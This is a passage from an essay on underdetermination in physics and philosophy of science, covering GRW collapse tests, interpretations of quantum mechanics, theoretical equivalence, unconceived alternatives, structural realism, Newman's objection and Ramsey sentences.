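In GRW's theory, collapse is a physical event that happens whether or not anyone is measuring. At random moments, the wave function of a particle shrinks to a small region around some point, most likely one where |ψ|² is large. The theory adds two constants, the rate λ of these collapses and the width r of the region. GRW suggested about 10⁻¹⁶ per second for λ and 10⁻⁷ metres for r.

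At this rate a single particle collapses about once in 300 million years, so experiments on single atoms give the standard results. A pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes ten million collapses every second. If the pointer is in a superposition of two positions a millimetre apart, the first collapse of any particle almost eliminates one of the two positions for the whole pointer.

Followers of GRW disagree about what matter is. Some say it is a continuous density spread through space. Others say it consists only of "flashes", one at the centre of each collapse, which means that nearly all the time an isolated hydrogen atom contains no matter.

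Unlike Bohm's theory, GRW's makes different predictions from standard quantum mechanics. Each collapse gives the particle a small random kick, and charged particles emit radiation when kicked, so ordinary matter should give off faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these X-rays in 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon, held in a dark matter detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They used data from July to November 2021 to test continuous spontaneous localization, a later version of the theory in which collapse is gradual.

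In this version the amount of radiation depends on λ/r². The physicists found no significant excess of X-rays and concluded that λ/r² is less than 0.003 per second per square metre, with 90% confidence. GRW's own values give 10⁻¹⁶/(10⁻⁷)², or 0.01, which is above this limit. In the statistical test, those values were 9.1 standard deviations from the best fit. *Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (2022) reports the best earlier limit of this kind, about 0.49 for a germanium detector, which was too weak to rule out GRW's values.

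The result does not refute the whole approach. Doubling r would reduce λ/r² to 0.0025, which is within the limit. Supporters could also assume that the random process behind the collapses is weaker at high frequencies, which would suppress the X-rays. Callender had predicted in 2020 that if experiments ruled out GRW's original values, supporters would choose others. They cannot do this indefinitely, because if collapse is too slow, the theory no longer explains why nobody sees a visible object in two places. The choice between GRW and its rivals is therefore a case of transient underdetermination, which experiments are gradually reducing.

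### The quantum state as information, and what physicists believe

Niels Bohr and Heisenberg held that a quantum system has definite properties only when someone measures it with a device described in classical terms. Physicists call a blend of their views the Copenhagen interpretation. More recent epistemic interpretations treat the quantum state as information. In QBism, a quantum state expresses one person's expectations about what she will experience. In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, a system has a state only in relation to another system. Such views explain collapse as the change in information when someone learns a result, but they give a much less detailed account of what exists.

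In 2012, Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published a theorem that rules out one form of this idea, in which each system has a real underlying state and a wave function records only incomplete knowledge of it. Two different wave functions could then be compatible with the same real state, just as two people with different information about a die can both be right. The theorem shows that this contradicts quantum mechanics if separately prepared systems have independent real states. It does not apply to QBism, because QBists do not think a wave function is knowledge of an underlying state.

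In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask which interpretation they thought best. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports the 1,101 answers:

| Preferred interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic or information-based | 17% |
| Many worlds (Everett) | 15% |
| Bohm–de Broglie | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational | 4% |

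Most of the rest gave some other answer or none. *Nature* later admitted that it should not have listed another view, consistent histories, together with many worlds. Only 24% thought that their preferred interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, a useful tool, or just the best one they knew. Of the respondents, 47% called the wave function a mathematical tool, 36% a partial or complete representation of reality, and 8% a description of subjective beliefs. Nearly half the experimenters favoured Copenhagen, compared with 33% of the theorists and 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) adds that researchers of all generations held a variety of views.

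Only about 7% of the people *Nature* emailed seem to have replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The results still support the claim that physicists who make the same predictions can disagree about what exists. But only about a quarter of the respondents chose Bohm's theory, Everett's or a collapse theory, the ones philosophers usually compare. Many of the others seem to calculate successfully without having decided what exists.

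### The colour of the sky

Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined by evidence*, argues that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the rivalry. The theories of Bohm and GRW describe a fixed number of slow particles. Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics also involves light, or particles that appear and disappear, which physicists describe using quantum field theory. Everett's interpretation applies to field theory without modification because it keeps the standard equations. The Bohm and GRW theories need new equations, and Wallace argues that nobody has found any that work for a realistic field theory.

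The difficulty arises because both theories give a special role to the positions of particles. Position is exact enough to appear in a basic law and is simply related to where a pointer is. Wallace knows of no variable in field theory that has both advantages. The mass and charge of an electron depend on the energy at which one measures them. Physicists describe matter as quarks and gluons at high energies, but this description breaks down at lower energies, where they need protons and neutrons. A law about particles would therefore have to specify a scale. That would make it inexact in much the same way as the laws about "measurements" that Bohm's followers reject.

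This affects everyday observations as well as particle accelerators. The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and an exact calculation of how blue it is needs a quantum theory of light. Physicists can calculate an atom's energy levels without such a theory, but they measure those levels through the light the atom emits. Even in the two-slit experiment with electrons, a phosphor screen usually turns each arrival into a flash of light. Bohm's theory guarantees the Born rule only for positions, so it has to account for each experiment all the way to a visible record. Wallace examined eight experiments that Maudlin uses to introduce quantum mechanics and found that all of them, as Maudlin describes them, involve a phosphor screen.

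Some supporters of Bohm reply that field versions of his theory already exist. Bohm's 1952 paper included a real electromagnetic field, and later authors have proposed models with particles that can appear and disappear. Wallace answers that these models do not handle interactions properly. His test is to calculate how electrons scatter off positrons, including the first corrections that field theory requires, and to follow the process to a recorded result. According to him, no existing version of either theory passes this test for even one prediction. The test seems fair for quantities such as the electron's magnetic moment, where the corrections are a large part of the evidence. It is less clearly fair for the colour of the sky, which a simpler model of slow charges and a real field might be enough to explain.

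Egg and Saatsi, responding to an earlier version of the argument, suggest that Everett's theory may not be adequate either, because it has trouble with probability. Wallace replies that rejecting Everett would not help Bohm's theory predict anything new. Egg and Saatsi also suggest that the attempts to extend Bohm's and GRW's theories are advanced enough to count as real rivals. Callender remarks that, to supporters of a rival theory, praise for Everett's easy success in new areas sounds like a thief boasting about how little he had to work, though Everettians see it the other way round. He thinks that Everettians value a theory's range, that Bohmians value the clarity of its explanations, and that no neutral standard decides between them.

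Wallace has the stronger argument in this last exchange. Range here means agreement with known data, and a theory's other virtues matter only when the data don't settle the choice. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity make nearly the same predictions for slow bodies in weak fields, but nobody thinks the evidence leaves the choice between them open. Wallace's further claim, that an equivalent rival will probably never appear, is less well supported. He reasons that it would be a miracle for a false theory to succeed so widely, but this assumes that success in prediction is good evidence of truth, which people who worry about underdetermination doubt.

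His argument also doesn't affect the equivalence within the theory of slow particles. Bohm's and Everett's theories still show that equal success in a limited area doesn't determine what exists there, though success in a wider area may decide between them.

### What the three theories agree on

If the evidence cannot decide between the theories, we could believe only what they have in common, but Callender argues that they share little beyond what is observable. In Bohm's theory, the electron in hydrogen's lowest state is at rest, whereas textbooks describe an orbit or a cloud. Callender also describes a beam that splits into an upper and a lower path, which cross and continue to two detectors. Physicists usually assume that a particle arriving at the lower detector took the upper path before the crossing. But in Bohm's theory particle trajectories cannot cross, so by symmetry the particles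 turn back at the midline, and a particle arriving at the lower detector took the lower path. In 1992 Berthold-Georg Englert and colleagues tried to use such a case against Bohm's theory. Callender objects that they assumed they already knew which path the particle really took.

Callender concludes that anyone who wants to believe what quantum mechanics implies about unobservable things must choose one of the theories. The philosopher Carl Hoefer prefers to give up most claims to knowledge about the quantum world and keep those of chemistry and biology. Fraser and Vickers, in *Knowledge of the Quantum Domain*, reject both options. They doubt that anyone can be confident enough in one theory when the experts have disagreed for so long. They also doubt that Hoefer can explain why a theory's success is evidence of its truth in chemistry but not in quantum physics.

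They defend the search for common ground with a test case: "The electron in a hydrogen atom transitions between discrete energy states." They compare this with saying that Alice travelled to Durham when one doesn't know whether she drove or took the train. The statement about Alice is less specific than either possibility, but it still rules out that she stayed at home.

All three theories get the same energy states from the same equation. In Bohm's and Everett's theories the wave function changes between these states in the same way, and GRW's collapses make very little difference to an atom. The word "electron" is a harder case, because in Bohm's theory charge and spin belong to the particle only through its wave function. Fraser and Vickers answer that a Bohmian will still agree that electrons have charge and spin, and disagree only about what makes this true.

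Fraser and Vickers treat tunnelling similarly. Callender had pointed out that in the usual textbook treatment, which uses an endless wave, no Bohmian particle bounces off the barrier. With a more realistic pulse, part of the wave passes through and part returns, and in Bohm's theory the particle goes with one part or the other. Fraser and Vickers suggest that in all three theories both results are "possible" and some "effective collapse" selects one for the observer. They admit that the notion of "effective collapse" may be too thin to count as knowledge.

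The hydrogen sentence seems to be true in all three theories, and it is about more than observations. That is compatible with Callender's view, since he allowed that a few isolated claims might be safe. But the example depends on the physics that Wallace discusses, because an excited hydrogen atom drops to a lower energy state only if it interacts with something else, usually the electromagnetic field. If Wallace is right, supporters of Bohm's theory and GRW expect their theories to yield the hydrogen sentence but have not yet fully derived it.

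## 1975 to 2025: how common are true rivals, and when are two theories one?

Physics has supplied only a few well-known pairs of theories that make the same predictions, and people have disputed nearly all of them. From the 1970s on, philosophers argued about how typical these pairs are and whether every theory has rivals that no evidence could rule out. They also asked how to tell whether two apparent rivals are really one theory stated in two vocabularies.

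### Quine's swapped electrons

Quine believed that a scientist who meets an unexpected observation can choose which of many connected beliefs to revise. Different choices lead to different systems of belief that all fit the observation. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), Quine wrote that "surely there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he gave no argument for this claim apart from his general picture of knowledge, so anyone who doubts that picture needs another reason to believe the claim.

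In the same paper, Quine noticed that some rivals are too trivial to count. Suppose we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one, since it implies that molecules are parts of atoms. But neither word occurs in observation reports, so the predictions are the same, and most people would say that the book contains the same theory in different words. Quine agreed. *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) quotes the test Quine proposed. Two formulations express the same theory if they make the same predictions and some reinterpretation of the predicates makes one logically equivalent to the other. Both conditions are needed. For example, swapping "green" and "grue" turns "all emeralds are green" into "all emeralds are grue", but these are different theories because they make different predictions.

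This test makes true rivals hard to identify, because nobody can check every possible reinterpretation. Quine still expected rivals to arise. A theory has to be short enough to state and yet imply endlessly many observations, so it usually needs extra claims, which he called "stuffing", to hold the rest together. Two theories might make the same predictions but have different stuffing. But he allowed that a reinterpretation reconciling them might exist and remain "forever undiscovered".

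In 1981 he suggested handling such a pair by spelling a disputed term differently in one of the theories, so that they would no longer contradict each other and both could be true. By 1986, according to Adeel, he had apparently given this up and held that only one of them was true. Respelling removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether the things each word is supposed to name exist.

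### Can anyone know that two theories will stay equivalent?

Laudan and Leplin replied in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that any finding of empirical equivalence is provisional. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their three premises:

1. What counts as observable depends on the knowledge and instruments available at the time.
2. A theory usually yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, such as other theories or facts about the apparatus.
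3. Scientists sometimes reject auxiliary assumptions and add new ones.

Two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, because those consequences depend on auxiliary assumptions that can change. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki 2025) gives an example of this dependence. Newton's laws imply a path for Uranus only if one also assumes which other bodies are pulling on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams assumed that there was another planet, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. In 1859 Leverrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly without an extra planet.

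Defenders of underdetermination can answer by comparing complete systems of the world instead of single theories. If a theory's predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions, they can count those assumptions as part of the theory, and continue until no outside assumption is left to change. New instruments wouldn't help anyone choose between systems that make the same predictions, because each system already implies what every possible instrument would show. If someone built a device that revealed absolute velocity, van Fraassen's rival Newtonian theories would all be wrong about what devices can detect.

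This reply is correct, but it makes the claim of widespread underdetermination harder to support. Nobody has written down one complete system of the world, let alone two equivalent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest reply, that a theory needs only some equivalent rival at any given time, and the rival can change over time.

Laudan and Leplin also denied that equivalent theories must have equal support. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of every region has changed, and that old iron-bearing rocks in a region are magnetised in a different direction from recent ones. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, although that claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism. Conversely, a prediction can come true without supporting the hypothesis it came from. Singh repeats their example of the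 hypothesis that reading scripture causes puberty in boys. If a thousand boys read scripture from the age of seven and all have reached puberty by sixteen, the prediction is correct, but it doesn't support the hypothesis, because boys normally reach puberty by that age anyway.

Evidence can therefore favour one of two equivalent theories if only that one is connected to a well-supported wider theory. Acuña and Dieks applied this argument to the ether, but it is less useful for complete systems, which have no wider theory outside them. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) criticises the underdetermination thesis, but he accepts that for a Bayesian no amount of observation can shift belief between two hypotheses with the same observable consequences. Any preference between them must come from the prior, as it did with green and grue.

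Even if a theory has one equally good rival, its other rivals may be worse. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, distinguishes the claim that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival from the claim that all its rivals are equally well supported. He argues that Quine needed the second, stronger claim to hold that it is reasonable to keep any theory whatever the evidence. The history of physics does not support the stronger claim. Experiments could not distinguish Einstein's theory from the final version of Lorentz's, but they did count against Abraham's theory of a rigid electron.

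### Norton's argument from short proofs

Norton is suspicious of the examples people use to argue that rivals are common. They usually present a few pairs of theories, and someone has to prove that the two theories in each pair make the same predictions, normally within a journal article. A theory makes too many predictions to compare one at a time, so the proof has to describe them all at once, using the theory's central terms, and then show that something in the other theory plays the same role. This is unlikely to succeed unless the two theories have very similar structures.

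Norton then argues that if each structure can be converted into the other without loss, the theories are probably one theory in two forms, like the mature versions of matrix and wave mechanics. If one theory has something extra, the other makes the same predictions without it, so the extra part is probably surplus structure. Either way, the pair is a poor example of two rival theories. Norton calls such pairs only "very strong candidates" for being versions of one theory, and accepts that someone like Lorentz can always insist that the extra part is real.

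He treats deliberately contrived rivals differently. According to one of these, God created the world in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. To predict which fossils exist, a believer has to work out what the ancient past of ordinary geology would have left behind, and then deny that this past happened. Both theories need the ancient past to get their predictions, so it is not surplus, and the fossils are good evidence for it. They don't support 4004 BC over any other date of creation.

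Norton's argument weakens the case that equivalent rivals are common, but it can't show that they are rare, because it applies only to pairs that somebody has proved equivalent. If some theories have equivalent rivals with completely different structures, nobody could prove the equivalence, so those pairs would never appear in the journals.

The argument also assumes that whatever a theory doesn't need for its predictions is probably unreal. The dispute over whether Bohm's particles are surplus shows how much can depend on this assumption. Norton says he does not take a side in that dispute.

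An example from cosmology is harder to treat as a difference in wording. General relativity allows universes that differ in overall shape but look the same to any observer, even one who lives for ever. Space might be infinite, or it might close up on itself but be so large that, as it expands, light can never get all the way round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Earman used such cases in 1993 to argue that we may fail to see more of them only because we lack imagination. Norton considers them too contrived to reveal much about evidence in real science, where cosmologists usually have further theories about what lies out of sight. Even if he is right, someone who believes there are infinitely many galaxies surely disagrees with someone who believes there are finitely many.

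### When to call off the dispute

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, ask when scientists are justified in declaring that two rivals are the same theory. They obviously are when the two differ only in using metric or imperial units, and nobody has to give anything up to agree. In real scientific cases, the paper argues, somebody does have to give something up.

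In a lecture course in Berlin in 1919, Einstein compared a laboratory at rest in a uniform gravitational field with one accelerating through empty space. A weight stretches a spring by the same amount in both. A classical physicist would say that gravity stretches the spring in the first laboratory and inertia does so in the second. Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of one situation, which meant giving up a distinction that earlier physicists had taken to be real.

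Frost-Arnold and Magnus think that Norton can agree with Laudan and Leplin on the principle that truly equivalent theories are identical. Norton starts from the theories' equivalence and concludes that they are probably identical, while Laudan and Leplin start from the difference between the theories and conclude that the equivalence may not last. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think it rash to apply either policy to every case, and suggest two considerations instead.

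Whether to treat a disputed element of a theory as real depends partly on whether future observations are likely to separate the rivals. Before anyone had detected a neutrino, physicists had good reason to expect that better instruments would do so, and treating neutrinos as a figure of speech would have been a mistake. By contrast, no improvement to existing instruments would help to detect absolute velocity. It also matters whether the disputed element helps scientists to develop the theory. The answers can change with time, so a physicist of the 1850s could reasonably have refused to give up the ether.

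This seems like good advice about when to stop arguing, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus do not present it as a rule. But usefulness is weak evidence about what exists. In 1926, physicists benefited from treating matrix and wave mechanics as one theory, although Muller later showed that the two were not yet equivalent at that time.

### Translating one theory into another

Logicians have a more exact standard, which doesn't require predicting the future of science. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can add to each theory definitions of the other's terms so that the two enlarged theories have the same logical consequences (Barrett and Halvorson 2015, *Morita Equivalence*).

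For example, suppose some people are standing in single file. One theory describes them with the relation x < y, meaning that x is ahead of y. Its axioms are:

- never x < x
- if x < y and y < z, then x < z
- if x ≠ y, then x < y or y < x

Another theory uses x ≤ y, meaning that x is ahead of y or is the same person as y. Its axioms are:

- if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y
- if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z
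- always x ≤ y or y ≤ x

Each theory can define the other's relation:

x ≤ y means "x < y or x = y"

x < y means "x ≤ y and x ≠ y"

With these definitions, the axioms of each theory follow from those of the other. To prove the first axiom for ≤, suppose that x ≤ y and y ≤ x but x and y are different people. Then x < y and y < x, so x < x, which contradicts the theory of <. The other axioms are no harder to prove. Translating a statement into the other theory and back also gives an equivalent statement. For example, x < y becomes "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y", which is equivalent to x < y because nobody is ahead of himself. A planet's coordinates x and y are related to x + y and x − y in much the same way, since each pair can be calculated from the other.

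Euclidean geometry is a harder case. One version describes only points, with relations such as three points lying on a straight line, and another describes only lines, with relations such as three lines passing through one point. Barrett and Halvorson point out that these versions can't be definitionally equivalent, because a definition only adds a new word for things a theory already describes. They therefore use a weaker standard, Morita equivalence, which also allows new kinds of object to be constructed from old ones.

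We can build lines out of pairs of distinct points. The pair (a, b) is equivalent to the pair (c, d) if c and d both lie in a straight line with a and b. For example, the points with coordinates (0, 0) and (1, 1) form a pair equivalent to the pair formed by (2, 2) and (5, 5). We then treat each complete set of equivalent pairs as a single object, a line.

One can build points out of lines in the same way, starting with pairs of lines that cross. The pairs (l, m) and (n, k) are equivalent if all four lines pass through the same point. Each complete set of equivalent pairs is then a point.

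This kind of translation preserves every statement about points and lines, and which statements follow from which, but not the number of things that exist. Take a tiny geometry with four points and a separate line for each pair of points, making six lines. Someone who thinks only points are basic will count four things, someone who thinks only lines are basic will count six, and someone who accepts both as basic will count ten. They all agree that there are four points and six lines, but they disagree about which are things in their own right and which are only constructions.

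The translation doesn't settle whether there is no fact about which objects are basic or there is a fact that nobody can discover. It also can't show that two theories have the same subject. The same axioms can describe people standing in line or moments in time, so a formal test has to be combined with some check on what the words refer to.

Another difficulty in applying these standards to physics is that logicians state them for theories in first-order logic, the basic logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) lists as an open problem how to apply them to theories that nobody has formulated in this way.

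According to the argument from precedent, an AI system might hold an ontology that people do not share. If that ontology differed from theirs as a geometry based on lines differs from one based on points, people could still translate everything the system represented, even though they shared none of its basic objects.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2001 and 2006 that the debate had concentrated on the wrong rivals. Some philosophers had devised methods for producing an equivalent rival to any theory, such as "the world behaves as the theory says when someone is observing it, and differently otherwise". Stanford replied that such methods only repeat Descartes's worry about a deceiving demon, which is no more a problem for science than for any other belief. Other methods, like van Fraassen's, add a claim to a theory that, according to the theory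 itself, nobody could have evidence for, so scientists can leave it out.

Stanford worried more about theories that nobody has thought of yet, which fit the existing evidence equally well but would make different predictions somewhere. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived. The same was true of Newton's mechanics when Descartes's was dominant, and of modern mechanics when Newton's was. Stanford argued that if scientists have repeatedly failed to think of well-supported alternatives, they are probably failing now. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill already suspected that there were many hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

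Many philosophers respond that they will take a rival seriously once somebody produces it. That policy is reasonable for choosing among existing theories, but it doesn't answer Stanford, who asked how much of the best theory we should believe. His historical argument is only as strong as the resemblance between past and present science, and he accepts that it is fallible. There are far more scientists today than in Newton's time, and they have far more evidence, so they may have missed fewer good alternatives.

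Unconceived alternatives are probably a better precedent for AI than the ether. Stanford's argument is about theories that human theorists have failed to imagine, and a learner with a different inductive bias might well arrive at one of them. Unlike Lorentz's final theory, that theory would eventually make a prediction that differed from ours.

### What settles real disputes

When the evidence doesn't settle which theory to choose, scientists often appeal to theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, wide scope, explanatory power and fit with other theories. Philosophers have mostly debated whether these virtues are signs of truth. Both sides have assumed that if the virtues were signs of truth, they would decide between rivals that fit the evidence equally well.

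Tulodziecki rejects this assumption. In a serious scientific controversy, all the contenders have virtues, which is part of why scientists take them seriously. A general proof that virtuous theories are more likely to be true would therefore help only if one side had the virtues and the other lacked them. She proposes instead that a virtue counts as a reason when it helps a theory answer a question that scientists are trying to settle at the time. Whether it does has to be checked historically for each case, and virtues give scientists a reason to choose between the rivals in only some cases.

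Her view fits untidy cases, but it does not guarantee in general that the winning theory is true. She takes one such case from Duhem. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by modifying its auxiliary assumptions, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although he could have modified them again. Duhem thought Biot had shown good sense, because at some point it is better to build a simple, solid system than to keep propping up an old one. Biot seems to have made the right choice between the two theories, but the wave theory that prevailed was wrong about what was vibrating, because it described light as vibrations in an ether.

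## 1928 and since 1989: structural realism and Newman's objection

The French engineer Augustin Fresnel did the most to develop the wave theory of light that replaced Biot's particle theory. He thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists have given up the ether, but they still use Fresnel's equations to calculate how much light a surface reflects. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall argued that this case shows what successful theories get right.

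Worrall wanted to reconcile two arguments, both described in Smithson's *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (2017). According to the no-miracles argument, it would be a miracle if a theory kept predicting new phenomena correctly without being at least approximately true. According to the pessimistic induction, scientists have rejected many theories that once predicted well, so today's theories are probably false too. Worrall answered that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, and that Maxwell's theory kept this structure. In his words, "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*). He proposed structural realism, the view that we should believe what our best theories imply about the structure of the unobservable world, and nothing more about that world. If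 it is right, two theories with different ontologies can still share something besides their predictions.

### Four percent from two theories

Suppose light falls straight onto a sheet of glass in which it travels n times more slowly than in air. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave amplitude r and the wave inside the glass amplitude t. For Fresnel, these amplitudes measured how far the ether moves. He assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together:

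1 + r = t

He also assumed that no energy disappears. The energy a wave carries each second is proportional to the ether's density, the wave's speed and the square of its amplitude. Fresnel took the ether in glass to be n² times as dense as in air. Since the wave travels at 1/n of its speed in air, a given amplitude carries n times as much energy, and

1 − r² = nt²

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

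1 − r = nt

and the two equations without squares then give r = (1 − n)/(1 + n). For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so r is −0.2. The reflected share of the energy is r², or 4 percent.

In Maxwell's theory, the amplitudes are strengths of the electric field. The part of this field parallel to the surface must be the same on both sides, so again 1 + r = t. The part of the magnetic field parallel to the surface must also be the same on both sides. For a given electric field, the magnetic field is n times as strong in glass as in air, and it has the opposite sign in the reflected wave, so 1 − r = nt. These are the same equations as before, so they also give 4 percent reflection.

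The agreement extends to light that arrives at an angle. If the ray makes an angle i with the perpendicular in air and j in glass, the reflected share is

sin²(i − j)/sin²(i + j) or tan²(i − j)/tan²(i + j)

The first formula is for light that vibrates parallel to the surface, and the second is for light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays. Both Maxwell's theory and Fresnel's give about 9.2 percent for the first and 0.8 percent for the second at 45 degrees.

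This example is unusually favourable because Maxwell's theory yields Fresnel's equations exactly, whereas Newton's law of gravitation survives in general relativity only as an approximation. Smithson notes that even Fresnel's equations fail for very intense light and hold only in certain kinds of material, limits that Fresnel did not know about. Worrall could accept all this, since he needed only approximate continuity. It was harder for him to explain what someone believes if they accept the equations but have no opinion about what r and t measure.

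### What Russell thought we could know

Bertrand Russell had already defended a more sweeping view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that we know the physical world only as the cause of our percepts, the colours, sounds and other things we perceive. He assumed that different percepts have different causes. So if we hear notes of several pitches, their causes must differ in some property that is ordered as the pitches are, but we cannot tell what that property is like in itself. His recommended attitude to the physical world was "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties".

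He defined structure exactly. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that members of the first stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the second's. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give the example of three people of different heights, three books at different prices and three suitcases of different weights. "Taller than", "more expensive than" and "heavier than" order each trio in the same way, though height has nothing in common with price.

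The mathematician Max Newman thought structure in this sense could even explain what it means for matter to consist of atoms. A plan of each station, together with a map on which every station is a dot, gives a good picture of the whole London Underground. Matter consists of atoms if its parts fall into groups in a similar way, and one can state this without describing what an atom is like.

Russell thought that structure left some questions open. He held that different percepts must have different causes, but that different causes can produce the same percept. A man half a mile away, for example, looks the same whether or not he is frowning. Russell wrote that we can therefore never be sure that no other theory would fit the known facts equally well.

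### Newman's reply

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, found Russell's view attractive but objected that it leaves us with almost no knowledge of the external world. If we know only structure, we can claim only that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure. Newman pointed out that this is true of any collection with the right number of members.

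Take four unobserved objects, a, b, c and d, and suppose that all we know is that some relation orders them in a line. In Russell's logic any set of ordered pairs is a relation. The set

(a, b), (a, c), (a, d), (b, c), (b, d), (c, d)

puts a first, b second, c third and d last. Any of the four could have come first, any of the remaining three second, and either of the last two third, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 sets of pairs that order the objects in a line. All 24 exist whether the objects are electrons, planets or ghosts. Someone who tells us that a relation orders these four things in a line has told us only that there are four of them.

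The same reasoning works for any structure. We can draw the structure as dots, with lines joining the dots that are related. We can then pair each dot with a different object, in any way at all, and define a new relation that holds between two objects when a line joins their dots. The objects now have the structure in the drawing. This requires only that there be at least as many objects as dots.

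Newman considered the reply that such a relation is fictitious because it is only a list of pairs. He answered that one can usually find a real relation that links the same objects. Suppose the structure links one object to each of three others, and we have named the four a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others and is more than a list. Russell's defender would then have to exclude trivial relations like this one and count only important ones. Newman thought this hopeless, because all we know about relations among unperceived events is which events they hold between. He also thought it absurd to make importance a basic quality of the world. Lewis later accepted something close to that idea when he argued that a minority of properties are natural.

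Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, perhaps closeness in space and time. Russell could then make the substantial claim that we know the structure of the world with respect to that relation. But if he allows that we know one relation directly, he needs a reason for not allowing more. Many readers have taken Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as a concession. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text, and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

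### Ramsey sentences

Applying Newman's objection to modern structural realism requires an exact account of a theory's structure. Worrall and Elie Zahar found one in the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In 1929 Ramsey described a way to rewrite a theory without its theoretical terms, by replacing each one with a variable and putting "there is some property or relation such that" in front of the whole statement. The result is called the theory's Ramsey sentence.

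The philosopher Grover Maxwell used a one-line theory as an illustration: if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Suppose we add that at least one radium atom does decay. "Radium atom" and "decays" are theoretical terms, while "clicks" describes something observable. The Ramsey sentence is:

There are properties X and Y such that at least one unobservable thing has both, and if any unobservable thing has both, a Geiger counter clicks.

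This follows from the original theory and also implies that a counter clicks, but it can be true even if radium doesn't exist. It is true whenever a counter clicks and at least one unobservable thing of any sort exists, because we can let X and Y both be the property of being that thing.

In 1985, four years before Worrall's paper, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived Newman's argument and warned that Ramsey's procedure "threatens to turn the empirical claims of science into mere mathematical truths". They argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided the world contains enough things.

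Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved a slightly corrected version of this as a theorem. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model whose observable part matches the observable world and which contains as many unobservable objects as the world does.

For one direction of the proof, suppose the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some relations among the real objects satisfy the theory, and the real objects with those relations are a model of the required kind. For the other direction, suppose the theory has such a model. Since the model's observable part is correct, we can pair its observable objects with the real ones in a way that preserves all the observable relations. Since it has the right number of unobservable objects, we can also pair those with the real ones in any way we like, as in Newman's argument. We then define new relations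 that hold between real objects exactly when the model's theoretical relations hold between their partners. The real objects, with these new relations, satisfy the theory, so its Ramsey sentence is true.

Ketland's example of time shows how much of its content a theory can lose. A realist might hold that the instants of time, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers. The Ramsey sentence implies only that some set of things has this structure under some relation. This weaker claim is true if the world contains at least as many things as there are real numbers, even if time itself comes in discrete steps.

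### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem depends on how Ketland sets up the problem:

- A finite number of axioms express the theory, so that one can combine them into a single sentence.
- The language divides objects into observable and unobservable ones and has separate variables for the two kinds.
- The Ramsey sentence replaces terms for relations among unobservable things and also "mixed" terms, which relate observable things to unobservable ones.
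- "There is some relation" covers every set of pairs, triples and so on, however arbitrary.
- A theory is empirically adequate if it has a model with the right observable part.

Some of these are awkward. A single relation such as "is a metre away from" has to be split into three, one between tables, one between electrons and one between tables and electrons. Ketland admits this is odd but thinks the structural realist's own division of the world requires it.

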